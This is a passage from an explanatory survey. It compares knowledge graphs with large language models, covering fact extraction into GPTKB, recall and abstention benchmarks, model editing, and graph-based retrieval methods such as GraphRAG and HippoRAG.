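3. Ask for triples about each of those things, and repeat.

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) gives the figures for the first large run. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, describe the next one, and Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, the most recent:

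| Run | Model | Triples | Named things | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPTKB | GPT-4o mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 |

Each triple in GPTKB 2.0 cost about $0.0002, while each assertion in Cyc cost roughly $7 to $10. The comparison is unfair to Cyc, because one of its general rules can replace many triples and because the GPTKB figure leaves out most of what OpenAI spent on training the model. But it shows that extracting facts from an existing model is cheap.

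Accuracy was mediocre in v1.5. An automated check of 1,000 triples against web pages rated 75.5% true and 19.5% false, and people who checked another 100 found 75% correct. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) collected 50 triples that they could not confirm. In 32 of these, the subject was real but the object was wrong, though usually closely related to the correct one. Such mistakes are harder to spot than nonsense. For example, one triple put William McKinley in the wrong congressional district of Ohio.

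GPTKB 2.0 did much better, with human checkers rating 94.5% of 200 triples true. Some of the improvement probably came from clearer labels rather than a more knowledgeable model. Version 1.5 identified things only by name, so "Munich" could be the city or the Steven Spielberg film. Version 2.0 gives each thing an identifier and a short description, as Wikidata does. A companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), reports that an automated checker rated 92.8% of triples true when it saw these descriptions and 80% when it did not.

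The identifiers also prevented some large errors. If the group had relied on names alone, the graph would have listed 365 members of the eurozone. With identifiers it listed 30, and the real number is 21.

In a sample of entities from GPTKB 2.0, a knowledge base built from a language model's answers, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, and checkers could verify that about 90% of those missing entities exist. Yet Wikidata has about 40 times as many statements. Neither comes close to containing the other, but GPTKB includes only what the model produced when asked, so the model may hold much more.

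### Rare facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked whether models get facts wrong because they never stored them or because they can't recall them. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the article's text up to where the fact appeared and seeing whether it could supply what came next. They tested recall by asking ordinary questions without the article.

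GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Answering immediately, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, but this fell to 11–12% when they could reason before answering. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show how much the popularity of a subject matters:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-visited fifth of articles | Most-visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
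| Stored facts recalled immediately | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | About 83% | About 96% |

The storage figures may be slightly too high because an article can help a model guess, though the researchers tried to leave out guessable facts. Even so, the right query will always find a triple that a graph contains, so a graph has no such gap between storage and recall.

Even an obscure Wikipedia article is fairly prominent compared with most specialist knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 6,000 questions that only an expert would be likely to answer, in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models had to answer from memory, without search or other tools. In November 2025 the best of them, Grok 4 and GPT-5, got 39% right. By autumn 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with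 68%. The real improvement is probably larger, because v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

Larger models also give more complete answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on obscure facts for which sources give more than one account. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave all the documented accounts 5.5% of the time on average, while the best model with over a trillion parameters did so 52.4% of the time. Larger models recall more rare facts, but a model that misses a third of expert questions still can't replace a good specialist database.

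Language models are particularly weak on exact codes. *Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (Jakovác and Telcs, 2026) cites experiments in which models could match only some of an ontology's identifiers to the right concepts, mostly those for concepts common on the web.

### Answering a question backwards

If a graph records that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, a query can start from either name and find the other. Language models have often failed to recall facts in both directions. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. They called this the reversal curse. Training a model to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" doesn't necessarily make it more likely to predict "Tom Cruise" after his mother's name.

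The problem is much smaller in newer models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when questions followed the direction used in the article, and 74% when they reversed it. When the model reasoned before answering, this gap shrank from nine points to two. In multiple-choice tests, most models did at least as well on the reverse questions, so they had apparently learned the connection but had trouble retrieving it.

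Reversal still caused many gaps in GPTKB v1.5. Only 16% of its marriages and 23% of its sibling relationships appeared in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages recorded in one direction and asked GPT-4.1 for the other. It gave the right person nine times, left 13 blank and was wrong about the rest. Their conclusion that the model "cannot judge relation symmetry" goes too far. The missing direction often starts from the less famous spouse, and the model may recall very little about that person even if it can judge that marriage is symmetric.

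Only one rule is needed to fix this in a graph, the same rule used to infer who Pierre Curie's wife was. Applying it to GPTKB would fill in the missing marriages at once, but would also copy any mistakes.

### Does the wording matter?

In 2019 Petroni and colleagues found that rewording a sentence could change whether a model got the fact right. Calderon and colleagues tested for this effect by writing each question in two ways, one close to Wikipedia's text and one in more natural English. They made 104 comparisons across 13 models and found no significant difference. This is good evidence that ordinary rephrasing no longer lowers scores, although a model could get the same share of questions right in both versions while missing different facts.

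The number of facts extracted from a model still depends on the language used to ask. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) extracted graphs about San Francisco from Google's Gemma 4, getting 63,900 facts when they asked in Spanish and 51,200 in English. They also report that repeated runs on one topic produce similar numbers of facts but different names for the same things, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". A program that joins facts by name will treat these as two temples.

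### Changing one fact

A volunteer can add a person's death date to Wikidata within minutes, but a language model's knowledge stops at the end of its training data. Ghosh and colleagues found 232 people in GPTKB v1.5 with a death date in 2024, and the monthly numbers dropped sharply towards June, the official end of GPT-4.1's training data.

Researchers have tried to update a model by changing a few weights, which requires knowing where the model stores a fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues gave a model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They scrambled the internal signals for "Space Needle" until the model stopped answering "Seattle", then restored the original signals a few at a time. The signals that brought the answer back were mostly in the model's middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. By changing weights in those layers, they could make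 a model write as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

This seemed to show where facts are stored, but in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the location was a poor guide to which layer to edit. Calderon and colleagues still describe it as an open question whether examining a model's internals can reliably show if it has stored a particular fact.

Editing a model is difficult partly because each weight helps to produce many facts. Changing weights to correct one answer can therefore alter unrelated answers, and the damage tends to build up over many edits. Related facts may also stay the same when they should change. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2023 with about 5,000 edits. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, the model should also be able to answer that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods often failed to update related facts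 in this way, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

These experiments used much smaller models than today's, but larger models also spread their facts across shared weights. In a graph, someone can replace a single triple without changing the rest. But any other stored triple that depended on the old fact is then out of date. The graph updates such consequences automatically only if it derives them with rules.

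### Giving a source

Wikidata's editors can attach a reference to each statement, but a language model's weights combine what it learned from billions of pages, with no record of which page supplied what. If someone asks for a source and the model can't look one up, it has to generate one from those same weights, and that source may not exist. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up.

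Extracting a model's facts into a graph doesn't show where the model learned them. GPTKB 2.0 records how the program arrived at each triple and how it decided which Munich was meant, but Hu and colleagues list the lack of references among its main limitations. Someone could search for supporting pages afterwards, but those might not be the pages the model learned the fact from.

### Admitting ignorance

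When a graph has no birthplace for someone, it returns a blank, whereas language models have been much more likely to guess. AA-Omniscience measures this by telling models to answer only if they are confident. It then reports the share of questions not answered correctly for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In November 2025 this rate was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, the two models with the highest accuracy.

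Language models guess when they don't know an answer partly because most tests give no credit for declining to answer, so developers have had an incentive to train them to guess. Training models to reason may not help. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, cites a finding that such training makes them worse at declining.

A model can also decline to answer too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a knowledge graph, two small models described the subjects of the questions equally well, but one made things up 30% of the time and the other 59%, because the first declined more often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all the questions, which lowers the risk of false answers but is not very useful.

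The best models have improved greatly since then. By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall score, 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. That score and its rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

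People don't usually tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident, so everyday results may be worse. Even so, a model that is wrong 5% of the time on expert questions compares quite well with a graph, since graphs contain mistakes too. Freebase also had no birthplace for most of the people in it, so a graph's ability to return a blank is only a modest advantage.

### Memory and search

Most people no longer use language models that answer from memory alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) notes that most recent models are designed to use web search, which helps most with obscure subjects and with questions that combine several facts. GPT-4o correctly answered about 38% of the short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test from memory, and in 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version that could search.

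Search largely makes up for a model's inability to update its memory, because the model can read a page written that morning. Search also gives the reader a source to check, although the page may be wrong or the model may misread it. For public facts, then, the alternative to a graph is a model that can read the web.

A model's memory still matters even when the model can search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to interpret the context and any acronyms in a question before it can search for the right thing. It also has to recognize when its memory isn't good enough, so a model that rarely guesses will make better use of search. Search engines get some of their answers from knowledge graphs, so a model that searches may be using a graph indirectly.

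### What can a graph still do better?

A graph can be queried for a count of what it contains. A query to GPTKB v1.5 returns 1,200,692 people, but when Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knew, it couldn't give a useful answer. They also asked whether it knew more men or more women, and marked its answer, men, as wrong because GPTKB v1.5 contains 1.16 women for every man. But the graph records a gender for only about 22% of its people, so ChatGPT may well have been right.

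Graphs have mostly lost their advantage in coverage of well-known facts, and models now cope well with different wordings. Newer models can often answer reversed questions if they reason first, and the best ones usually decline when they don't know. Scale has not given models a source for each stored fact, a safe way to change a single fact, or guaranteed recall of what they have stored. Graphs still have these advantages, which help people who have to check and maintain information. This fits the resource claim but gives little support to the foundation claim, since models acquired so many facts without anyone first writing them down as triples.

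The remaining advantages matter most for information that was never on the public web, such as a hospital's record of a patient's allergies or a company's current stock. Training on public text can't supply these facts, and a web search won't find them. Somebody has to store them where they can be corrected, in a graph, an ordinary database or a set of documents, and a language model needs a way to read them.

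## When does giving a language model a knowledge graph improve its answers?

A language model can answer questions about documents that were not in its training data if a program finds the relevant passages and puts them in its prompt. This method, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), usually has four steps:

1. A program splits the documents into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
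3. When someone asks a question, the program converts it in the same way and picks the closest passages, often five or ten.
4. The language model reads the question and the passages and writes an answer.

This plain version needs no graph, but it has a weakness: it compares each passage with the question separately. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" This is a multi-hop question, which means the answer combines two or more separate facts. Plain retrieval ranked the article about Erik Hort first, followed by articles about Horton Park in Minnesota and the English county of Hertfordshire. Hort was born in Montebello, New York, so the model also needed the article about Montebello, which the question doesn't mention.

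A graph can supply the missing link. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues' system, HippoRAG 2, had already extracted the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello). It matched the question to this triple, then followed the graph to the article about Montebello, which is in Rockland County.

A person could find the answer without a graph by reading the first article and then looking up Montebello. Language models can now do this too, so a graph has to produce better answers than both a single search and a series of searches.

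### Ways to add a graph

If the facts are already in a graph, a language model can translate the question into a formal query. For Hort, the query would be (Erik Hort, born in, *x*), (*x*, located in, *y*) and (*y*, is a, county), where *x* and *y* are unknown. The database returns every match, which makes this method good for lists and counts. But the query fails if the model chooses the wrong relation or the graph lacks one of the facts.

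A more forgiving method is to find the entities named in the question, collect the triples around them and give these to the model as text. Linders and Tomczak (2025), in *Knowledge Graph-extended Retrieval Augmented Generation for Question Answering*, note that there are often too many triples to include. In one set of test questions, 27% of the entities had more than 1,000 triples. An earlier system called KAPING kept only the triples most similar to the question. It did worse when it looked two steps away from the entity instead of one, and irrelevant triples made the model's answers worse than if it had been given no added facts. Linders and Tomczak had a language model split each question into simpler ones before retrieving triples. This improved accuracy on multi-hop questions but slightly lowered it on questions about a single fact.

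Often there is no graph, only documents. GraphRAG, which Darren Edge and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2024, builds one:

1. A language model reads each passage and lists the entities and relations in it, with short descriptions.
2. A program merges the lists into a graph and groups closely connected nodes into clusters.
3. The language model writes a summary of each cluster.
4. To answer a broad question, such as what the main themes of the documents are, the model drafts partial answers from the summaries and then combines them.

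Step 4 is GraphRAG's global search. GraphRAG also has a local search, which starts from the entities in the question and collects the material around them.

HippoRAG 2 also uses a language model to extract triples, but uses them mainly to find passages. It links each passage to the names and phrases in it, and links phrases that mean nearly the same thing. Given a question, the program finds the triples that match it best, and a language model removes the irrelevant ones. The program then simulates following links at random from the nodes in the remaining triples, repeatedly jumping back to those nodes. It adds the passages visited most often to the prompt.

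### An early test on company databases

In 2023 Juan Sequeda and colleagues published some of the best-known evidence for graphs. They tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance company's data. In one test, they gave it the layout of the company's tables and had it write queries in SQL, the standard database language. In the other, they gave it an ontology and had it write queries for a knowledge graph of the same data. Its accuracy was 16.7% with SQL and 54.2% with the graph. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right with SQL and over a third with the graph.

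Sequeda worked for data.world, a company that sells knowledge graph software. GPT-4 also had more help in the graph condition, because the ontology described the data more clearly than the table layout did. Similar descriptions might have improved the SQL results, so the experiment is better evidence for explaining a database to a model than for storing the data as triples. Models have also become much better at writing queries since 2023.

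In 2024 Dean Allemang and Sequeda also used the ontology's rules to check GPT-4's queries, and had the model repair those that broke them. Accuracy rose to about 72%, and the system returned "I don't know" in another 8% of cases.

### Graph and plain retrieval on the same documents

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most careful comparisons. Every method used the same documents, and the same small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the answers. The scores for single facts and linked facts include partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, while the rest are percentages of correct answers.

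| Questions | Plain retrieval | HippoRAG 2 | GraphRAG (local) | GraphRAG (global) | Triples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts (Natural Questions) | 64.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 | 34.3 |
| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 25.0 |
| Several news articles (MultiHop-RAG) | 67.0 | 70.3 | 69.0 | 64.4 | 41.2 |
| – about the order or timing of events | 30.7 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 53.3 | 18.7 |
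| – with no answer in the articles | 96.0 | 85.7 | 80.1 | 19.3 | 98.7 |

Plain retrieval was best for single facts, and the better graph methods were about three points ahead on multi-hop questions. The differences were much larger for some types of question. Graphs helped a lot with questions about time, but they also made the model more likely to answer when it should have said that the articles didn't contain the answer. With GraphRAG's global search, it correctly said so less than a fifth of the time.

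Giving the model only triples was by far the worst method on every row but the last. Han and colleagues found that only about two-thirds of the correct answers on the first two test sets appeared anywhere in the extracted graph, so no search method could have found the rest there. The methods that did well also gave the model text, so in these tests a graph was much more useful as an index to documents than as a replacement for them.

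*When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with old novels and medical guidelines. On simple facts, HippoRAG 2 and plain retrieval scored within two points of each other. On questions that required reasoning across passages, HippoRAG 2 beat plain retrieval by 53.4% to 42.9% on the novels, but only by 62.0% to 58.6% on the guidelines. Microsoft's GraphRAG also beat plain retrieval on reasoning about the novels, but it did much worse on the guidelines, where it got 38.6% of simple facts right and plain retrieval got 64.7%.

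The graph may have helped more with the novels because a novel can spread connections over hundreds of pages, while guidelines state many of them explicitly. The experiment did not test this explanation.

Whether a graph helps also depends on the form of the question. *GraphRAG-Bench* (2025) reports that graph retrieval improved answers to true-or-false questions but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions, where loosely related material could distract the model.

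Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues designed HippoRAG 2 because earlier graph methods had this kind of problem. Across seven test sets, their strongest plain retrieval method averaged 57.0, GraphRAG 49.6 and the original HippoRAG 53.1. HippoRAG 2 averaged 59.8 and did slightly better than plain retrieval even on single facts. Han and colleagues, who had no stake in the system, found it nearly four points worse than plain retrieval on single facts. They used a different embedding model, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that whether HippoRAG 2 does worse on single facts depends on the set-up.

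HippoRAG 2 improved retrieval more than it improved the answers. On three multi-hop test sets, it found about seven percentage points more of the relevant passages than the best plain method, but its answers scored only about four points higher.

### Why the first results looked better

Edge and colleagues introduced GraphRAG and reported that its answers to broad questions were more comprehensive than those from plain retrieval in 72% to 83% of comparisons. They had a language model judge which of two answers was better, because a question about the main themes of a million words has no single correct answer. Other researchers adopted this kind of test.

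Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, found that the judge tended to pick whichever answer came first. When it compared two sets of answers from the same system, LightRAG, changing the order could produce a gap of more than 30 points. The judge also picked longer answers more often and sometimes gave a different verdict when asked again.

Some of the questions were also poor. One, generated for a Harry Potter novel, was about how to predict box office success, which no retrieval method could answer from the book.

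Zeng and colleagues wrote questions that were closer to the text, showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders, made the answers similar in length and repeated the test. LightRAG, which had beaten plain retrieval by 72% to 28% under the old procedure, now finished slightly behind it. FastGraphRAG still beat plain retrieval, but by less than ten points. These results particularly damage the earlier claims because Zeng and colleagues based their questions on a graph of the text, which should have favoured graph methods if it favoured either side.

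Cluster summaries remain a reasonable choice for broad questions. Han and colleagues also showed the judge the answers in both orders, and it consistently found GraphRAG's global answers more diverse but plain retrieval's answers more comprehensive. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the preference for whichever answer came first was weaker but didn't disappear.

### Can repeated searching replace a graph?

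In agentic search, the language model chooses what to search for, reads the results and decides whether to search again. It can look up Erik Hort's birthplace, find "Montebello" and search for that next, so it discovers the connection while answering instead of relying on a graph that stored it in advance.

*Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes graphs unnecessary. The researchers tried three kinds of search agent, each with plain retrieval and with five graph methods. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly, averaged over three test sets of each type. The graph figures use the best graph method for each set.

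| Search method | Single facts: plain | Single facts: graph | Multi-hop: plain | Multi-hop: graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 46% | 46% | 25% | 52% |
| Search-o1 (searches when it needs to) | 41% | 42% | 25% | 47% |
| GraphSearch (splits up the question and checks evidence) | 54% | 59% | 33% | 65% |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 49% | 50% | 28% | 53% |

Fan and colleagues concluded that agentic search narrows the gap but that graphs are still better for complex questions. The averages only weakly support a narrowing, because the multi-hop gap fell from 27 points to 22 with Search-o1 but rose to 32 with GraphSearch.

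The size of the gap is also hard to trust, because plain retrieval had to search all of Wikipedia as of 2018, while the graph methods had the much easier task of searching only the material supplied with the test questions. When Han and colleagues gave both methods the same documents, the best graph method led by three points on HotpotQA, compared with 28 in Fan and colleagues' test with a single search. The two experiments also used different models and scoring, but the difference in documents probably explains much of the discrepancy.

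Han and colleagues also let their small model alternate between reasoning and searching, which generally helped every method. Graph methods usually stayed ahead on questions about several articles, and plain retrieval stayed ahead on questions about single facts. This is better evidence that a graph can still help when a model searches repeatedly, at least if the model is weak.

Stronger models may need the graph less. When Fan and colleagues moved from a model with 7 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, the average gap on four test sets fell slightly, from 7.8 points to 7.2, though it grew on MuSiQue, one of the multi-hop sets. Both models are far weaker than the leading agents of late 2026, which can keep searching for much longer. A fair test of those agents would give them the same documents and the same budget with and without a graph.

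### Microsoft's figures for Foundry IQ

In November 2026 Microsoft added knowledge graphs to Foundry IQ, its search service for AI agents. *Foundry IQ Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports that combining graphs with plain retrieval improved evidence recall, the share of the necessary evidence that the system found, by 43% in one example. The combination also used 52% fewer tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Both figures come from Microsoft, which sells the product.

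The more informative test used questions about American companies' filings with the securities regulator. Microsoft reports 93.5% correct answers with a graph and 26.1% with plain retrieval. Plain retrieval found 72% of the necessary facts on average, but it found all of them only 27% of the time. The system with the graph answered every counting question correctly, while plain retrieval answered only 17.6% of them correctly because a single missing fact is enough to make a count wrong.

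The reason for the graph's advantage is convincing, but the size of that advantage probably isn't typical. Microsoft chose six kinds of question that suit a graph, such as counting, finding what two things have in common and finding what is missing. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 46 questions, with three in one category. Baeke (2026) also warns about the small numbers in *Notes of the week*, a blog summary of the announcement. For direct questions about single facts, Baeke gives Microsoft's results as 98% with a graph and 96% with plain retrieval, which used about three times as many tokens.

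### What a graph costs

Han and colleagues took just over two minutes to prepare one collection of news articles for plain retrieval and about 93 minutes to build GraphRAG's graph of it. Fan and colleagues reported that building a graph cost $13.19 per million tokens of text with GraphRAG and $2.85 with HippoRAG 2. LinearRAG had no language-model fees because it links the names in passages without working out how they are related. It still beat plain retrieval on the multi-hop questions, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from linking passages that mention the same thing and doesn't require triples.

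Some methods also take a lot of processing each time someone asks a question, because they make the prompt much longer. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, plain retrieval added about 900 tokens to the prompt and HippoRAG 2 about 1,000, while GraphRAG's local search added nearly 39,000.

Using a cheaper language model to build the graph can make the graph worse. Han and colleagues built one graph with GPT-4o mini and another with the stronger GPT-4o, then had the same larger Llama model answer questions from each. Its accuracy on the news questions was 65.8% with no graph, 71.2% with the GPT-4o mini graph and 75.1% with the GPT-4o graph. But its accuracy on questions with no answer was 91.4% with no graph, 88.7% with the GPT-4o mini graph and 81.1% with the GPT-4o graph, so it answered when it shouldn't have more often with the better graph.

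Someone also has to maintain the graph. *How knowledge graphs work in Foundry IQ* (Baeke, 2026) describes building one from 246 invented documents about a consulting firm. The service called a language model once for each of 628 passages and produced about 3,100 triples. It can update the graph by processing only new or changed documents, and each triple links to its source passage so a person can check it. But without a list of known people, the service treated "Amira" and "Amira El Idrissi" as two people, so a count of her projects would be wrong even if every triple were accurate.

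GraphRAG's summaries create more work, because a new document can change which entities belong together and make old summaries out of date. Correcting a triple by hand may not be enough if the error came from the extraction model, because the model can make the same error again the next time it processes that passage.

### What automatic construction changes

AutoSchemaKG (Jiaxin Bai and colleagues, 2025) builds both the triples and the ontology automatically. A language model extracts facts and events in whatever words fit the text, then groups them into more general categories. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AutoSchemaKG has turned more than 50 million documents into graphs with over 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion edges. Cyc's staff took decades to reach about 1.5 million concepts. Cyc's rules are more general, but even allowing for that,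 writing facts down no longer has to be the bottleneck.

Agreeing on what the facts mean is still difficult. If a model can invent relations freely, it might record "worked on" from one document and "was part of the team for" from another. A program that counts only the first will miss people. Gao and colleagues rate such graphs low for counting and comparison, below graphs with a fixed set of relations and well below ordinary database tables. These ratings are their own judgement, but they point to an awkward trade-off, since counting was one of the clearest advantages of Microsoft's graph.

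People could edit the ontology in Microsoft's graph. According to Baeke, refining the automatically generated version raised the number of distinct extracted facts by 40%. This is another vendor figure, but it suggests that an hour spent defining relations may now be far more useful than an hour spent writing triples.

### Graphs as memory for agents

An AI agent that works with someone for months needs to remember earlier conversations. Zep, a company that sells memory software, stores them in a graph that records when each fact started and stopped being true. If a user moves from Boston to Denver, the software keeps the old address but marks it as no longer current, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

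In January 2025, Zep's staff reported results on LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories. GPT-4o got 71.2% of the questions right with Zep's graph and 60.2% with the entire history in its prompt. The graph cut the prompt from about 115,000 tokens to 1,600 and the response time by about 90%. But accuracy fell on questions about what the assistant had said. The comparison also doesn't isolate the graph's effect, because any method that picked out the right passages would have shortened the prompt.

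Mem0, a rival company, published a more direct comparison that April. Its basic system saves short notes in plain text, and a variant adds a graph. On LoCoMo, another test of conversational memory, the graph raised the overall score only from 66.9% to 68.4%. It helped with questions about time but lowered the score on multi-hop questions, the kind for which people usually recommend graphs, from 51.2% to 47.2%. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt scored highest, at 72.9%, but was much slower.

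Mem0 and Zep disagreed about Zep's score on LoCoMo. Mem0 first reported 66%. Zep replied with 84% and later revised this to 75%, while Mem0 recalculated the score as 58%. Since the same product's score can vary this much with the set-up, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one product is better than another.

Han and colleagues provide evidence from outside these companies, although they tested HippoRAG 2 and not Zep or Mem0. On LoCoMo, HippoRAG 2 scored 52.5 and plain retrieval scored 51.1. HippoRAG 2 was better at combining information from several conversations, but it used about three and a half times as many tokens in total. For an agent that mostly needs to recall someone's preferences, a searchable set of notes is probably enough. A record of how facts changed is more useful to an agent that has to know what was true on a particular date, though a graph isn't the only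 way to store one.

### When is a graph worth building?

A graph is most likely to help when the answer depends on joining, comparing or counting facts from many documents. The graph also needs reliable names and relations, and there must be enough questions to justify building it. A consulting firm that often needs to know who has worked with which clients could meet all these conditions. Someone with a few documents and a question about one date would get little from a graph.

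Keeping the text alongside the graph usually works best. On the news questions, Han and colleagues found that 13.6% of answers were right only with GraphRAG's local search and 11.6% only with plain retrieval. Giving a larger Llama model the results of both methods improved on the best single method by 6.4%. Having a model choose one method for each question took less computation, but the improvement was only 1.1%.

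Language models perform most of the steps in all these systems. In Baeke's example, a model extracts the triples from the documents. For each question, a model decides whether to search the text, the graph or both, and the agent's model then writes the answer. People still supply the ontology and the list of known names, but the ontology consists partly of English descriptions that the extraction model has to interpret. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected people to write a large store of knowledge so that machines could then learn to read, whereas here a machine has to read the documents before the graph can exist.

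## Does human-level AI still need explicit knowledge?

In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc that had no everyday common sense. He answered, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." Chaudhri and colleagues (2025) quote this and think the question is still open. But they acknowledge great progress on tasks that Lenat had in mind for Cyc, such as translation, speech understanding and correcting grammar, with much of it coming from neural networks and knowledge graphs.

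People who still want a large store of explicit knowledge argue that a machine can't think as well as an educated adult without one, and that people can't check or trust a machine without one. These two claims are easy to confuse, but the second has much better support.

### What a trustworthy AI would have to do

Lenat and Marcus list 16 abilities that a general AI should have before people trust it with anything where mistakes are costly:

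| Area | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Deduction, generalizing from examples, analogy, finding the best explanation, weighing arguments for and against |
| Complicated statements | Handling "every" and "some"; handling hopes, fears and beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs |
| Changing circumstances | Revising conclusions when new information arrives; tracking the context in which something is true |
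| Itself and other people | Explaining its answers, knowing what it doesn't know, working out what other people know and want |
| General | Explicit ethical principles, enough speed, enough skill with language and the physical world, broad and deep knowledge |

In 2023 they thought language models struggled with most of these. ChatGPT said that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave the wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. Today's chatbots handle such questions easily, although people rarely write down facts this obvious.

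Explanation is the requirement that best supports explicit knowledge. A user should be able to keep asking "Why?" until the answers reach first principles, and every fact in those answers should have a known source. Lenat and Marcus admit that this is a higher standard than people usually apply to one another. A machine could therefore match an educated adult and still fail to meet it, so the standard is a requirement for trust, not for human-level ability.

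Cyc was built to meet this standard. Lenat and Marcus imagine asking it which language Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, speaks at home. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home. But if Cyc's knowledge base also contains the statement that most people in Vitoria speak Basque at home, Cyc uses the more specific argument and answers "Basque". This answer would probably be wrong, because most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. A reader could see from the record of Cyc's reasoning exactly which statement to correct.

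### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc often knew too little, reasoned too slowly for conversation and understood English less well than ChatGPT. They suggested five ways to combine the two kinds of system:

1. Each system looks for arguments against what the other one says, to catch false statements.
2. Cyc generates millions or billions of common-sense statements, and developers train language models on them.
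3. The language model translates English into CycL, and Cyc corrects the result.
4. Cyc works out what follows from the latest statements in a conversation and passes this to the language model.
5. Cyc looks for a chain of reasoning that could explain a pattern somebody has found statistically.

Lenat and Marcus tried using GPT-3 to translate English into CycL, Cyc's formal language. Their test question asked whether the listener had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. In GPT-3's formula, the date was touching the object and nothing represented the listener, although the CycL looked almost right at first. They hoped that even a garbled draft would be easier for Cyc to work from than the English alone.

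They also had a plan for improving the drafts. Cyc could already use templates to turn its own CycL into stilted English. It could give those sentences to the language model to translate back into CycL, then check the translations against the originals. This would supply a huge number of examples with known answers, although sentences written from templates are much more regular than the ones people write.

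Checking a chatbot's statements, correcting its translations and drawing conclusions from a conversation all require translating ordinary English into CycL, so Cyc's weak English hindered most of the plan. The fifth idea could avoid this problem. Cycorp had already tried it with the Cleveland Clinic, using databases of patients' DNA and diseases. Statistical analysis had linked many mutations to diseases, but a lot of the links were spurious, so Cyc searched for a causal chain behind each one. In one example, a mutation lies next to a gene, the gene's protein affects a chemical reaction, and after about ten steps the patient develops osteoporosis unusually early.

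Each chain usually made another prediction, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, that researchers could look for in the patient database. This is the most convincing of the five ideas because the data could prove Cyc wrong. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many chains passed this test.

Chaudhri and colleagues describe newer systems, including one from Amazon, in which a language model translates documents into formal statements, a reasoning program checks claims against those statements, and people review the results. This is close to what Lenat wanted, but the statements come from the documents rather than from common-sense knowledge that people wrote by hand over decades.

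### The call for a new shared resource

Chaudhri and 31 co-authors wrote their paper after a 2025 workshop attended by more than 50 researchers. They want a public collection of knowledge that people can inspect and verify, and they give several reasons:

- Robot builders currently have to write the necessary knowledge of the world afresh for each project.
- Detecting false information relies heavily on human experts.
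- In biomedicine, a drug may increase or decrease a gene's activity depending on the context, and much of the evidence is uncertain. Bare triples handle both of these badly.

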